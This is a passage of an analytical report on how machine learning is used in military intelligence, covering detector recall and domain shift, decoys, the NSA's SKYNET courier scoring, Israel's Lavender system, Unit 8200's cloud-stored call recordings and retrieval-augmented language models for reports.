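An analyst who reviews all 5,090 alerts and finds 90 real launchers can calculate the detector's precision but not its recall, because the alerts don't show how many launchers it missed. Finding 90 would be an excellent result if the region held 100 launchers and a dismal one if it held 900, and the analyst couldn't tell which from the alerts. CSIS describes people validating AI-produced labels in the Maven Smart System, which also measures only precision. When analysts complain about false alerts, a manager may be tempted to raise the detection threshold. This improves precision but also removes some real launchers from the alerts, and analysts don't complain about those because they never see them.

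The only direct way to estimate recall is to have people check a sample of what the software rejected. When launchers are rare, a simple random sample has to be very large. Suppose analysts spend 14 hours on 10,000 rejected tiles and find nothing. At 95 percent confidence, the software could still have missed about 300 launchers, so its recall could be as low as 23 percent. If analysts repeated the check every day for 30 days and still found nothing, and if conditions had not changed, they could conclude that the software was missing no more than about ten launchers a day.

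A better design samples more heavily where misses are likely:

| Rejected tiles | Number | Tiles checked | Each launcher found represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score just below the threshold | 20,000 | 5,000 | 4 |
| Lower score, close to a road | 100,000 | 5,000 | 20 |
| Everything else | 874,910 | 5,000 | 175 |

If analysts find two launchers in the top group, they estimate that it holds eight. If they find none in the bottom group, it could still hold up to about 520. They should still check the bottom group, because a launcher that the software confidently mistakes for bare ground ends up there.

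Analysts can avoid much of this work if they have another source. If radio intercepts have located 40 launchers and the software flagged 30 of them, its estimated recall is 75 percent, with an uncertainty range of roughly 60 to 86 percent, and nobody had to look at an empty tile. But crews that use their radios may also be careless about hiding, in which case recall for other launchers is lower. Testers can also photograph their own vehicles in the field and add those tiles to the stream, though the vehicles may not resemble the enemy's.

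In any of these designs, the sampled tiles should be mixed in with ordinary alerts, because analysts will probably look less carefully at a tile if they know the software has already cleared it. The rejected data must also be available to sample, so a drone that transmits only its detections would need to store its video or send a few random frames as well.

### Sixty percent against 84

The best-known comparison between Maven and people dates from 2024. York (2024) reported in the *Kyiv Independent* that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven was closer to 60 percent and dropped to 30 percent in snow. York was relaying Bloomberg, which had published Manson's feature *AI Warfare Is Already Here*. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, also draws on Bloomberg, but it refers to identifying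 "objects" in tests, not tanks. It attributes the 84 percent to analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army unit that developed the Maven Smart System for targeting.

That difference in wording matters because finding a tank somewhere in a large photograph is harder than naming a vehicle that somebody has already pointed out, and "identify" could mean either. Neither York nor the DeepLearning.AI summary gives the number of images, how long the soldiers had for each, or a false positive rate for the software or the soldiers. Without that rate, 60 percent is hard to judge, since software could reach 100 percent by flagging everything. Manson told Hendrix that she saw a demonstration at the Corps in about 2023, so the figures probably describe software that is now at least three years old.

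Newer official figures tend to measure things other than accuracy, such as speed. In his May 2025 speech, Whitworth said that nothing in targeting was more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants, but he offered the models' speed as the best measure of the year. Their latency, the time they take to process an image, had improved by 80 percent. A faster model may still make the same mistakes. Whitworth also announced that NGA had accredited two models under a new scheme meant to show that they are reliable.

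The 2024 figures, even if they are right, compare performance on images that somebody examined, so they don't show that armed forces should leave the search to people. Suppose 100 tanks are spread over a day's imagery, and analysts have time for 5 percent of it and recognise 84 percent of the tanks they see. They will find about four. Software with a recall of 60 percent searches all the imagery and flags 60 tanks. If analysts then check each flagged image, they remove false alerts but also discard about ten real tanks. That leaves 50, about twelve times what they would have found alone.

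When soldiers and software examine the same images, the gain depends on whether they miss the same tanks. If the software finds only tanks that the soldiers also find, the combined total stays at 84. If they never miss the same tank, they find all 100. Only Maven's algorithm spotted the person in the bushes, so people and software do not always miss the same things, but one case does not show how often software finds what people overlook. According to Manson, this detection began to win over even Maven's own sceptical supporters, although she described the software as "extremely shonky for years after that".

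Labelling imagery is tedious, and according to Trajectory Magazine it leads to burnout and errors from fatigue, whereas a detector's performance does not decline over a shift. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) argues that software is already mature at detecting changes over wide areas and at following vehicles and ships over time. Pierson, who used to direct analysis at NGA, criticises her own profession for treating the software's output as merely advisory even when models outperform people working alone. The Modern War Institute (2026) at West Point is more reserved. It says that algorithms can work at a larger scale than people but are not necessarily more accurate, and that they help when the object sought has a definable signature. This fits the arithmetic above, in which the software does better overall because it examines every image, although it does worse on each one.

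### Snow, sand and unfamiliar places

The fall from 60 to 30 percent in snow is the most worrying of the 2024 figures. Maven's training data was weighted towards deserts, according to the DeepLearning.AI summary. A network trained on desert images may learn that a tank is a dark shape with a hard shadow on pale, even ground. Snow covers the outline, softens the shadow and changes the background. Researchers call this difference between training images and new ones domain shift.

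When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the American AI was not adapted to Ukraine, to snow or to tanks, Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). The Americans gathered more satellite images, called in companies such as Microsoft, and retrained the algorithms overnight on the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv. The software then began to find things. But a column of tanks on a road is among the easiest targets to detect in a war, so this early success is little evidence that the software could find single vehicles under trees.

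Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps also noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it (Probasco, 2024, *Building the Tech Coalition*). The Corps could make such repairs quickly because it ran development in 90-day cycles tied to exercises, but this repair began because soldiers happened to notice the problem. During an exercise, soldiers can know where the vehicles are, but in a war they may be unable to tell whether a detector has stopped finding tanks or there are none in the area.

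Recent tests outside the Pentagon confirm that the problem persists. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens et al., 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on military footage that no public model could have trained on. The 3,316 frames, with 10,683 labelled objects, came from a site in France and a snowy one in Norway. They showed people, cars and armoured vehicles, including Soviet-designed T-72 tanks, some partly hidden by trees or rain. The best detector came close to an average precision of 30 out of 100. That is a poor score, though it does not mean that the detector found 30 percent of the objects, because average precision combines results from all confidence thresholds.

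Bigger models did better, which is a problem for drones with small computers. All the models struggled with small objects seen from the air. They processed images of 640 by 640 pixels, and shrinking a high-definition frame to that width would shorten a 20-pixel vehicle to about 7 pixels. Liezenga and colleagues also further trained each model on VisDrone, the collection of civilian drone photographs. This improved results on aerial footage but worsened them on ground-level footage, so retraining for one setting can harm a detector in another. They concluded that training on images from the intended setting is "still crucial". Their data can't show how much the snow mattered, because all the aerial footage came from France and all the ground-level footage from Norway.

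Vehicle detectors can lose accuracy in a new country even in good weather. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) labelled cars in more than 4.7 million small aerial images from New Zealand and Utah for *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, a project of Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army's research laboratory. They brought all the images to the same resolution, 12.5 centimetres per pixel, but detectors trained in one region still did worse in another, where roads, buildings, light and types of vehicle differed.

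One way to adapt a detector to a new region uses an image generator. People mark only whether each photograph from the region contains a vehicle, which is much quicker than drawing a box around each vehicle. The generator learns from these photographs to make artificial ones, software locates the vehicles in them, and the detector trains on the result. This raised average precision by 4 to 23 percent over detectors trained only on the old region. An armed force would first need photographs of the new region that show the enemy's vehicles, and before a war it may have few.

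Switching sensors does not avoid the problem. Infrared cameras work at night, but *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) describes similar shifts between infrared data sets, caused by differences in sensor, weather, altitude and place. Manson told Hendrix that spray on a drone boat's lens could make an algorithm lose track of a ship. Many published scores come from tests that don't cover such conditions. *SULAND v2* (2026), a study of software that looks for landmines on the ground, points out that few researchers in its field have deliberately tested detectors on unfamiliar soil, vegetation or light, so their results may not show which detector would work best in new conditions.

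*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), warns that a targeting algorithm moved to a new environment will produce outputs that are confident and wrong. For example, a detector trained on desert imagery can give a snow-covered rock a score of 0.9 because its training data included no snow-covered rocks. The drop in performance would be manageable if the scores dropped too, since the software would then raise fewer alerts and somebody might ask why.

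NGA keeps many models, each tailored to a different situation, as Whitworth explained in GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*. That should help, provided that someone switches models when conditions change, for example from an autumn model to a winter model when snow first falls.

### Decoys and camouflage

Unlike weather, an enemy deliberately tries to defeat a detector. Camouflage lowers recall by making launchers look like their surroundings, and decoys lower precision because the detector mistakes worthless objects for launchers.

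Suppose that new camouflage halves recall in the regional search, so that the software finds 45 launchers instead of 90. The number of alerts falls from 5,090 to 5,045, well within day-to-day variation, so nobody would notice the missed launchers from the volume of alerts. An analyst who did count fewer launchers might conclude that the enemy had withdrawn them.

Now suppose that the enemy sets out 200 decoys, and the detector also flags 90 percent of them. These 180 extra alerts add little to the workload, but a good decoy can fool an analyst who would quickly dismiss a shadow. If the analysts discard every shadow and no decoys, they are left with 270 apparent launchers, of which 90 are real. Other sensors can help, since a decoy that looks right in a photograph may lack a warm engine or give the wrong radar echo. To fool those sensors too, the enemy has to build more expensive decoys.

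Every copy of a detector makes the same mistakes, so a paint pattern that defeats one copy defeats them all, whereas human analysts differ in what they notice. Designers of such patterns can also exploit features that a neural network uses but a person would ignore.

Retraining can close the gap, but it takes new examples. Pierson writes that developers need pictures of non-targets as well as targets, and that the non-targets often matter as much. To learn to reject decoys, a detector needs images of known decoys. She adds that security classification rules routinely keep developers from the data they need to keep up with an adversary, and that approval procedures freeze models at one version. An enemy can therefore stay ahead by changing camouflage more often than the Pentagon approves new models.

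### What the object is for

The discussion so far concerns whether an object of a given class is present, but a class can be broad or narrow. Liezenga and colleagues merged tanks, trucks, cars and buses into a single "vehicle" class, so even a perfect score in their test would not show that a detector could tell a tank from a bus. Pierson writes that identifying something as a tank is often enough for general analysis, while targeting may require telling a T-72 from the newer T-90. Labels this specific are harder to get and go out of date as the enemy modifies its equipment.

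A better detector may not help determine what a building or vehicle is being used for. A building keeps its shape when its use changes. Defense One (2026) reported that the Iranian girls' school US forces struck in 2026 had once been part of the military base next door, and that American intelligence apparently missed the change. Nor does a vehicle's outline show who is inside. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that in Syria in 2019, US forces attacked a vehicle that Maven had detected and people had missed, but a survivor says it was carrying farm workers home. To judge function, an analyst needs context such as children arriving each morning, a new fence or a sign on a gate. Software can detect each of these, but only if somebody has thought to look for them and the records are current.

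Intent is even harder to detect, because a launcher that leaves its garrison may be going to an exercise, a repair shop or a firing position, and all three can look alike for the first few kilometres. Developers can collect thousands of labelled pictures of launchers, but they have very few examples of launchers on the way to a real attack, and in those cases the crews were trying to look ordinary. Pierson begins with the example of October 1962, when American photo interpreters found Soviet missiles in Cuba. The photographs showed what the objects were and roughly where they stood, but President Kennedy and his advisers then spent days arguing about why Moscow had put them there.

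## How do machines pick out people in bulk phone and movement data?

A photograph can show a launcher leaving its garrison, but intelligence services search phone records to find who ordered the move and who carried the order to the crew. For each call, the phone company logs the two numbers, the time, the duration and the mast that handled it. This log is metadata, meaning it doesn't include what the callers said. Agencies use the word "selector" for a phone number or SIM card they can search for.

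Software can search bulk data, such as a whole country's call logs, by following a suspect's contacts, looking for particular habits, or scoring every phone on how closely it resembles phones that known suspects have used.

### Contact chaining and shared journeys

Contact chaining starts from one selector, such as the phone of a known courier. Every phone that has exchanged calls with it is one hop away, and the contacts of those phones are two hops away. If each phone has 100 contacts and no two phones share any, the chain reaches 100 phones at one hop, 10,000 at two and a million at three. Real contacts overlap, which reduces these totals, but one busy phone number can raise them again. If the courier once called a bus company with 50,000 customers, all of them are two hops from him. Analysts have to remove such numbers from the chain, which requires somebody to decide which ones are harmless.

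Chaining misses people who never phone each other, but software can still link them if their phones travel together. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, gathered roughly five billion phone-location records a day. It ran them through a program called CO-TRAVELER to find phones whose movements crossed those of known targets, according to Dawn's *Killed by mistake*, citing the Washington Post. Fifty passengers on a bus from Peshawar to Lahore will connect to the same masts at the same times for hours, so one shared journey is very weak evidence of a link. Shared journeys on several days are better evidence, although two commuters who take the same weekly bus would produce those too.

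### Patterns of life

A pattern of life is a person's routine as it appears in the data, including where their phone is at night, which towns they take it to, and when it is off. The fullest public account of a search for such patterns comes from two NSA slide presentations on SKYNET, a programme that looked for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan. The Intercept made them public in 2015 with the article *U.S. Government Designated Prominent Al Jazeera Journalist*, which was based on documents from the whistleblower Edward Snowden.

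One of the presentations, NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), has the subtitle *Applying Advanced Cloud-based Behavior Analytics* and explains where the data went. The NSA acquired call records in bulk from major Pakistani phone companies, converted them to a common format and sent them to several computing clouds, where software summarised how each phone had travelled. Analysts could then ask who had gone from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, and whom the traveller had called on arrival. The software also looked for habits that might give a courier away. Most of them have ordinary explanations as well:

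| Habit listed in the slides | Why a courier might have it | Who else might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Little use, incoming calls only | He waits for instructions | Someone who can't afford to make calls |
| Frequent swapping of SIM cards or handsets | He wants to break the chain of contacts | Someone who uses whichever network is cheapest |
| Frequent switching off | He wants to hide his route | Someone with an unreliable power supply |
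| Repeated trips between the same cities | He carries messages | A lorry driver or a student |

Many ordinary phones can show the same suspicious combination of habits, because one way of life can produce them all. Suppose that 5 percent of ordinary phones show each of the four habits. If the habits were unrelated, only about 340 of 55 million phones would show all four. But if one phone in 1,000 belongs to a lorry driver who saves money on calls, swaps SIM cards and switches the phone off overnight, those drivers alone would account for 55,000 phones.

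According to the slides, analysts also looked for places where a promising traveller regularly stopped, listed every phone connected to the local mast at those times, and checked for a "sidekick" who made the same trips. They then repeated this with the phones they found. Each round can find an undiscovered accomplice, but it will also bring in people who happen to live near the meeting place.

### Scoring by resemblance

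Analysts chose the habits in the table. In supervised scoring, software instead learns which features matter from examples that people have labelled. The software first turns each phone's record into a row of numbers, such as calls received per day or masts visited per week. SKYNET used 80 such features. The software then compares the rows for known couriers' phones with those for ordinary phones.

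The NSA tried two ways of making the comparison. The simpler one averages the known couriers' rows into a single typical courier, called a centroid, and scores every other phone by how close it is to that average. The other, a random forest, combines many decision trees, each of which sorts phones through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the phone was in more than ten towns in a month. Each tree is built from a different random portion of the examples and features, and a phone's score is the share of trees that classify it as a courier's.

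The score measures how closely a phone's record resembles those of the known couriers, not whether its owner has ever carried a message. A smuggler, a travelling salesman and a courier may use their phones in much the same way, and the software has no information that would distinguish them. It also learns to recognise only the kind of courier that the agency has already found. If all the known couriers belong to one network that travels by road through Peshawar, a courier who takes another route or leaves his phone at home will get a low score.

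An analyst who doubts a launcher detection can look at the photograph. A phone record can't be checked this way because it doesn't contain the courier's message, so confirming the result requires other evidence, such as an informant, a recording or a search. This matters in war because whether someone may be attacked depends largely on what that person does. Belonging to a suspicious network is not enough alone, as Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* points out.

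### SKYNET's test on seven phones

The other presentation, the NSA's *SKYNET: Courier Detection via Machine Learning* (2012), reports how well the scoring worked. The agency had about 55 million selectors that had appeared in Pakistan and had not appeared outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. Selectors are phones and SIM cards, so the number of people was probably somewhat lower. The agency knew of seven courier selectors, each a phone number paired with a SIM card, which it linked to al-Qaeda's senior leadership. It did not use contact chaining, because it wanted to find people who had no visible link to the seven but used their phones in the same way.

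To test the method, the analysts removed one of the seven pairs and trained the software on the other six, together with ordinary Pakistani phones. They checked how high the removed pair scored, and repeated this for each of the seven. They compared the scores with those of 100,000 randomly chosen phones, assuming that none belonged to a target. They set the threshold so that the software missed half of the couriers, and counted the ordinary phones that scored above it.

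The table shows the false positive rates from the slides and what they would mean for all 55 million phones. The last column assumes that 1,000 of those phones belonged to couriers, so a recall of 50 percent gives 500 correct alerts.

| Method | False positive rate at 50% recall | False alerts in 55 million phones | Precision with 1,000 couriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 27.5 million | 0.002% |
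| Centroid, all features | 20% | 11 million | 0.005% |
| Random forest, seven known pairs | 0.18% | 99,000 | 0.5% |
| Random forest, with extra labels | 0.008% | 4,400 | 10% |

The figure of 1,000 couriers is an assumption and is probably too high. With 100 couriers, the best version would give 50 correct alerts and the same 4,400 false ones, a precision of about 1 percent.

Like the launcher detector, the best version could still narrow a search. If there were 1,000 couriers, one in ten flagged phones would belong to a courier, compared with one in 55,000 phones overall. Treating everyone on the list as a courier would still be wrong nine times in ten.

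### How far to trust the two rates

All this assumes that the NSA's rates are accurate, but they are based on very small counts. With seven couriers, the threshold for missing half of them depends on the middle score. If that phone had scored slightly lower, the false positive rate might have been several times higher. If the software finds four of seven, its true recall could be anywhere from about 18 to 90 percent. A false positive rate of 0.008 percent means that eight phones out of 100,000 scored above the threshold. By chance, that number could easily have been four or fifteen, which would mean about 2,000 to 8,000 false alerts in the whole country.

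The seven pairs may not be seven separate cases. When the analysts grouped phones by similarity, the courier phones mostly ended up together. This could be because couriers have a recognisable way of life, as the NSA hoped, but it could also be because these couriers worked the same route or one man used two of the phones. If one man did use two, the software could recognise the phone left out of training by its resemblance to his other one.

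Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, made similar criticisms of the programme in SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people*. He said that random forests are a good algorithm, but that the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate. The slides describe keeping each courier out of training before testing on it, but do not mention doing the same with the 100,000 ordinary phones. A random forest can come close to memorising its training examples, so if it was trained on those phones as innocent examples, it would hardly ever flag them in testing. The false positive rate would then be higher, perhaps much higher, on the millions of phones that were not in the training data.

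The NSA had already noticed how much the comparison group matters. In its first experiments with the centroid, the two kinds of error occurred at equal rates of 10 to 20 percent. Performance became much worse once the analysts compared the couriers only with phones that had appeared in Pakistan, had stayed in the region and did not belong to the United States or its closest intelligence partners. Couriers are easy to tell apart from foreign visitors, so including many visitors in a test makes any method look more accurate.

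The improvement from 0.18 to 0.008 percent came from extra labelled examples. According to the NSA's slides, analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers from the matching reports and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. A number can appear in such a report even if its owner only rented a courier a room. Choosing the examples by their travel is also partly circular, because travel is one of the things the software then learns to look for.

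The NSA's slides also give a mean reciprocal rank of about 1/10. This is the average of 1 divided by each courier's place in the ranking, so a few highly ranked couriers can produce that figure even if the typical courier ranks far below tenth. For example, the average would be about 1/10 if two of the seven couriers came second and fifth and the others were thousands of places down. Something like this probably happened with the first random forest, because about 180 ordinary phones scored higher than its median courier.

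### The top of the list

The NSA then ran the software on all 55 million phones. Of the 500 with the highest scores, 21 were already under surveillance, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. The agency took this as a sign that it was "on the right track". The result is evidence that the scores were related to what interested the NSA, though a phone under surveillance doesn't necessarily belong to a courier. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's spy agency, people the NSA linked to al-Qaeda and the Taliban, and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". The slides don't show what happened to the other 479.

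On one slide, the highest-scoring person among those who had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore was "probably" Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, the Islamabad bureau chief of the television network Al Jazeera. The slide describes him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and notes that he works for Al Jazeera. Zaidan denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden in person and received several of his taped messages, so his work took him to the places and people a courier would visit.

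Zaidan's case shows how a score can correctly measure a person's resemblance to a target and still misidentify him. Files from bin Laden's compound suggest that al-Qaeda regarded Zaidan as a journalist with whom it felt comfortable. In 2010 bin Laden wrote that the Americans might be monitoring journalists without their knowledge, and mentioned Zaidan in particular. Spies would have had an obvious interest in a phone that might lead to bin Laden, whatever its owner's loyalties, but none of this evidence supports calling Zaidan a member of al-Qaeda.

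SKYNET probably did not give Zaidan that label. The slide includes his number in a US database of suspected terrorists, so the government seems to have listed him before the software flagged him. The presentation gives no evidence for the listing, and the NSA declined to explain it. If the listing was wrong, the NSA was using a mistake as an example of the software's success, and his high score would have made the listing look better founded.

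### Did the scores lead to strikes?

Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents* (2016) cites an Ars Technica report from the same year that the programme's methods might have led the NSA to mislabel thousands of innocent Pakistanis. The NSA's own rates imply thousands of false alerts. But the slides do not show that anyone was killed because of a score, and they contain no rule for turning a score into a strike. In the presentation on cloud analytics, a "human in the loop" evaluates and prioritises the travel reports after the software has run.

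Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", and other documents from Snowden showed that metadata often helped to identify drone targets. Just Security thought that programs like SKYNET probably did not choose targets alone and that their results were more likely one source among several. That seems the best reading of the evidence, but it is still unclear how much weight SKYNET's scores carried. An officer might also treat a high score, an informant's report and a drone video as independent evidence, even if the score had prompted the other two.

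In *Zaidan v. Trump*, decided by the US District Court for the District of Columbia in 2018, Zaidan argued that being on the SKYNET list had put him on a list of people the United States intended to kill. The judge accepted for the purposes of the case that SKYNET had listed him, but called the rest speculation because he had not identified anyone on the SKYNET list whom the United States had targeted. The court dismissed his claim for lack of standing. It did not find that he was absent from the kill list, and someone in his position would have little means of getting the evidence the court wanted.

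### The same arithmetic at the airport

European governments run a civilian search of this kind on air passengers. Airlines send them booking data, and software compares it with police databases and with set criteria for terrorism and serious crime. The real error rate is secret, but *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar, 2025) cites an estimate that a system with 99.9 percent accuracy would still wrongly flag 500,000 passengers a year in the EU. European law requires a person to check every match before the police receive it.

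The researchers also asked 1,550 Finns how many false positives they would accept for the sake of safety. Their answers came to 14.7 percent of air passengers, and 9.7 percent if governments extended the system to sea travel. The estimate of 500,000 implies about 500 million passengers, so 14.7 percent would be more than 70 million people a year. Wernick and colleagues suggest that Finland's high trust in its authorities may explain this tolerance, but they also wonder whether people can take account of harm to others. A wrongly flagged passenger usually faces nothing worse than further checks, so the survey doesn't show how many errors people would accept in a list of people to bomb.

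### Lavender and Gospel

According to Israeli intelligence officers, Israel has used a list in that way. Drawing on interviews with six unnamed officers, *Lavender*, an investigation by Yuval Abraham published in +972 Magazine in April 2024, described a system of that name. It also identified the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, as the author of a 2021 book that advocated a machine to generate thousands of potential targets. He had written the book under the pen name Brigadier General Y.S.

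The sources describe Lavender as a supervised scoring system much like SKYNET. *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands* (Meyer, 2024) reports that Israeli intelligence trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including photographs, phone data, communication patterns and social media connections. Lavender then gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list had as many as 37,000 names.

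Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings, tunnels and other structures as targets, rather than people. It uses drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data, according to Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*. A third system, Where's Daddy?, reportedly tracked the people Lavender had marked and alerted the military when they came home, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. The three outputs fit together because bombing a named person also requires a place and a time. Errors also accumulate across the systems. If each were right 90 percent of the time and their errors were unrelated, all three would be right only 73 percent of the time.

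Lavender's labels had a weakness similar to that of SKYNET's search for the word "courier". The training data included some civil defence workers. If the developers labelled them as militants, the software would treat the habits of rescue crews as signs of militancy and give other rescue workers higher scores.

The meaning of a feature could also change. Wood and colleagues list frequent changes of residence among the behaviours that raised a person's score. Moving often may have distinguished people in hiding from their neighbours before the war, but it distinguished almost nobody once bombing and evacuation orders had driven most of Gaza's population from their homes. A tank detector has the same problem when it first encounters snow, except that in Gaza the attacker's own operations caused the change.

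The sources said that Lavender was about 90 percent accurate in identifying militants. This probably means that 90 percent of the people on its list were militants, so about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not. If it meant 90 percent of everyone Lavender scored, some 200,000 of Gaza's about two million people would have had the wrong label, far more than the list could account for. The mistakes probably clustered among the lower scores. If the top 10,000 names were 99 percent correct, the other 27,000 would have been only 87 percent correct.

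One source said that he reviewed each target for about 20 seconds before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure that it was a man, and that people often acted only as a "rubber stamp", according to Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), which excerpts the investigation. At that pace, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 26 working days, compared with more than nine years at half an hour each. Checking that the target was a man would catch few mistakes, because the known militants were presumably almost all men, so most of the people wrongly flagged for resembling them would have been men too.

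### What Israel denies, and what later accounts change

The Israeli military rejected this account. According to Meyer, it said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said it strikes only military targets and follows the rules on proportionality and precautions. IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* includes another part of the statement, in which the military mentioned "information management tools" that help analysts gather and analyse intelligence.

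Part of this fits the officers' version, since a database that cross-references sources can also rank the people in it, and the military may not regard a ranking as a prediction. But if Lavender scored people on their resemblance to known militants, the claim that no system tries to predict who is a terrorist is misleading at best. The military could settle this by describing what the database produces for each person.

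Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, also dispute the first reports. In a footnote citing later reporting by Dwoskin (2024), they write that the account of operators with only seconds to decide on a strike was probably incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept under their rules of engagement. This usefully corrects the image of officers overwhelmed by a fast machine, but it contradicts the original investigation less than it seems to. The investigation's sources said the army had given officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the underlying data. Commanders who make such a rule have chosen a level of confidence, and that choice could lead to 20-second reviews.

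In 2026 Wood and colleagues observed that information about Lavender still comes mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Six officers described the same system, so their accounts are hard to dismiss, but they may have worked in only some of the units that used it and at different stages of the war. The claim that Lavender ranked people seems well supported, but the 20-second figure comes from one person describing his own practice, and nobody has published the test behind the 90 percent figure.

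### Unit 8200's recordings in Microsoft's cloud

SKYNET used records about calls, but Unit 8200 stored the calls themselves. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that the unit had been keeping recordings of Palestinians' mobile phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank in a separate area of Azure, Microsoft's commercial cloud. People in the unit described its aim as "a million calls an hour". The arrangement with Microsoft followed a meeting in late 2021 between the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, and the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the system came into use in 2022.

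Leaked Microsoft files indicated that the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data in the company's Dutch data centres by July 2025. Reporters equated this with about 200 million hours of audio, which would take one person 100,000 working years to hear. Their estimate assumes 128 kilobits a second, a typical rate for music. Mobile phone speech can take a tenth of that, so the same space could hold about two billion hours, though some of the data may have come from other units or not have been calls.

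A traditional wiretap begins only after someone comes under suspicion. Storing everyone's calls lets an analyst take a name that the software has just flagged and listen to what that person said before anyone suspected them. These recordings could clear an innocent person, because they may contain evidence of conduct that metadata lacks. They also give an analyst who is looking for a reason to act far more material to search. Sources in Unit 8200 told the reporters that the recordings had helped to prepare air strikes in Gaza.

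Microsoft said Nadella had not known what data the unit planned to store. In May 2025 the company had said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the August reports it opened a second review, with an outside law firm. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the military's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, saying its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. It continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

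Microsoft made this decision using its own business records, without opening the customer's files. A cloud provider can tell how much a client stores and which services it buys, but may have to learn from journalists what the data is. The recordings were apparently gone by the time Microsoft acted. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved them out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first article.

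## What can language models do with intelligence reports?

Unit 8200's recordings may total hundreds of millions of hours, and Lavender's scores do not show what people said in them. Finding that out requires transcribing and translating the recordings, searching for the relevant conversations and writing up what they mean. Armed forces now use large language models for parts of this work. These models are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next.

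Early tests found language models better at summarising than at reasoning. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) questioned Microsoft's Copilot, then running on GPT-4 Turbo. It summarised a handbook and a mission report well, but its answers to other questions changed from one day to the next for no apparent reason. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024) reached a similar conclusion using intelligence exercises in which models had to connect many documents. Both tests used models that are now several generations old.

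### From a question to a cited answer

An analyst might ask a language model whether a missile unit has used a particular farm since March. The model's training data won't include last week's secret reports, so other software has to find them and pass them to the model. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. *GeopoliticalQA* (Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built for 415 public reports on wars, sanctions and other security matters.

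Their software first cut the reports into 55,353 passages, most of them a paragraph or two long. It turned each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. For every question, one search looks for passages that contain the same words and another for passages with a similar embedding. The first is good at finding a unit number or a rare name, and the second can find a report that calls the farm an "agricultural compound". A simple formula merges the two rankings:

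score = 1/(60 + rank by words) + 1/(60 + rank by meaning)

A passage ranked third in both lists scores 0.0317, while one ranked first in one list and tenth in the other scores 0.0307. The software keeps the eight passages with the highest scores.

The system places the passages, about 1,500 words in all, in the model's context, the text that the model processes before it answers. The context also contains the question and an instruction to use only the passages. The model writes its answer one fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of all the text before it, and cites a passage by number after each claim. If the passages contain no answer, the model should report that instead. But it generates citations the same way as the rest of the text, so a cited passage may not support the claim.

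Many systems also let the model call other programs. For example, the model can write a database query to count the nights on which trucks stopped at the farm. An ordinary program then runs the query and adds the result to the model's context. This is usually safer than letting the model count the records itself, though a query with the wrong time zone will return a wrong number that looks as plausible as the right one.

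Retrieval is another form of triage, because the answer depends on only eight of the 55,353 passages. A report that gives only the farm's grid reference may not be among them. If it is not, the model's answer would correctly state that the passages contain no sign of a missile unit, and an analyst who checked every citation would find no error.

In October 2026 Solopova and colleagues published a test with 5,525 questions. All 15 search methods returned a passage from the right report among the first ten results at least 93 percent of the time. This may overstate how well they would work in practice, because a model wrote the questions from the reports themselves, and an analyst often doesn't know what a useful report would say. The six models tested, all with downloadable weights, struggled to answer the questions even when they received the right passages, especially questions about risks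 or about what the evidence implied. The test's reference answers were not fully reliable either. A fairly small model wrote them using only the passages it had retrieved, and a stronger model that checked them gave 8 percent the lowest mark for faithfulness to their sources.

### When the software chooses the next search

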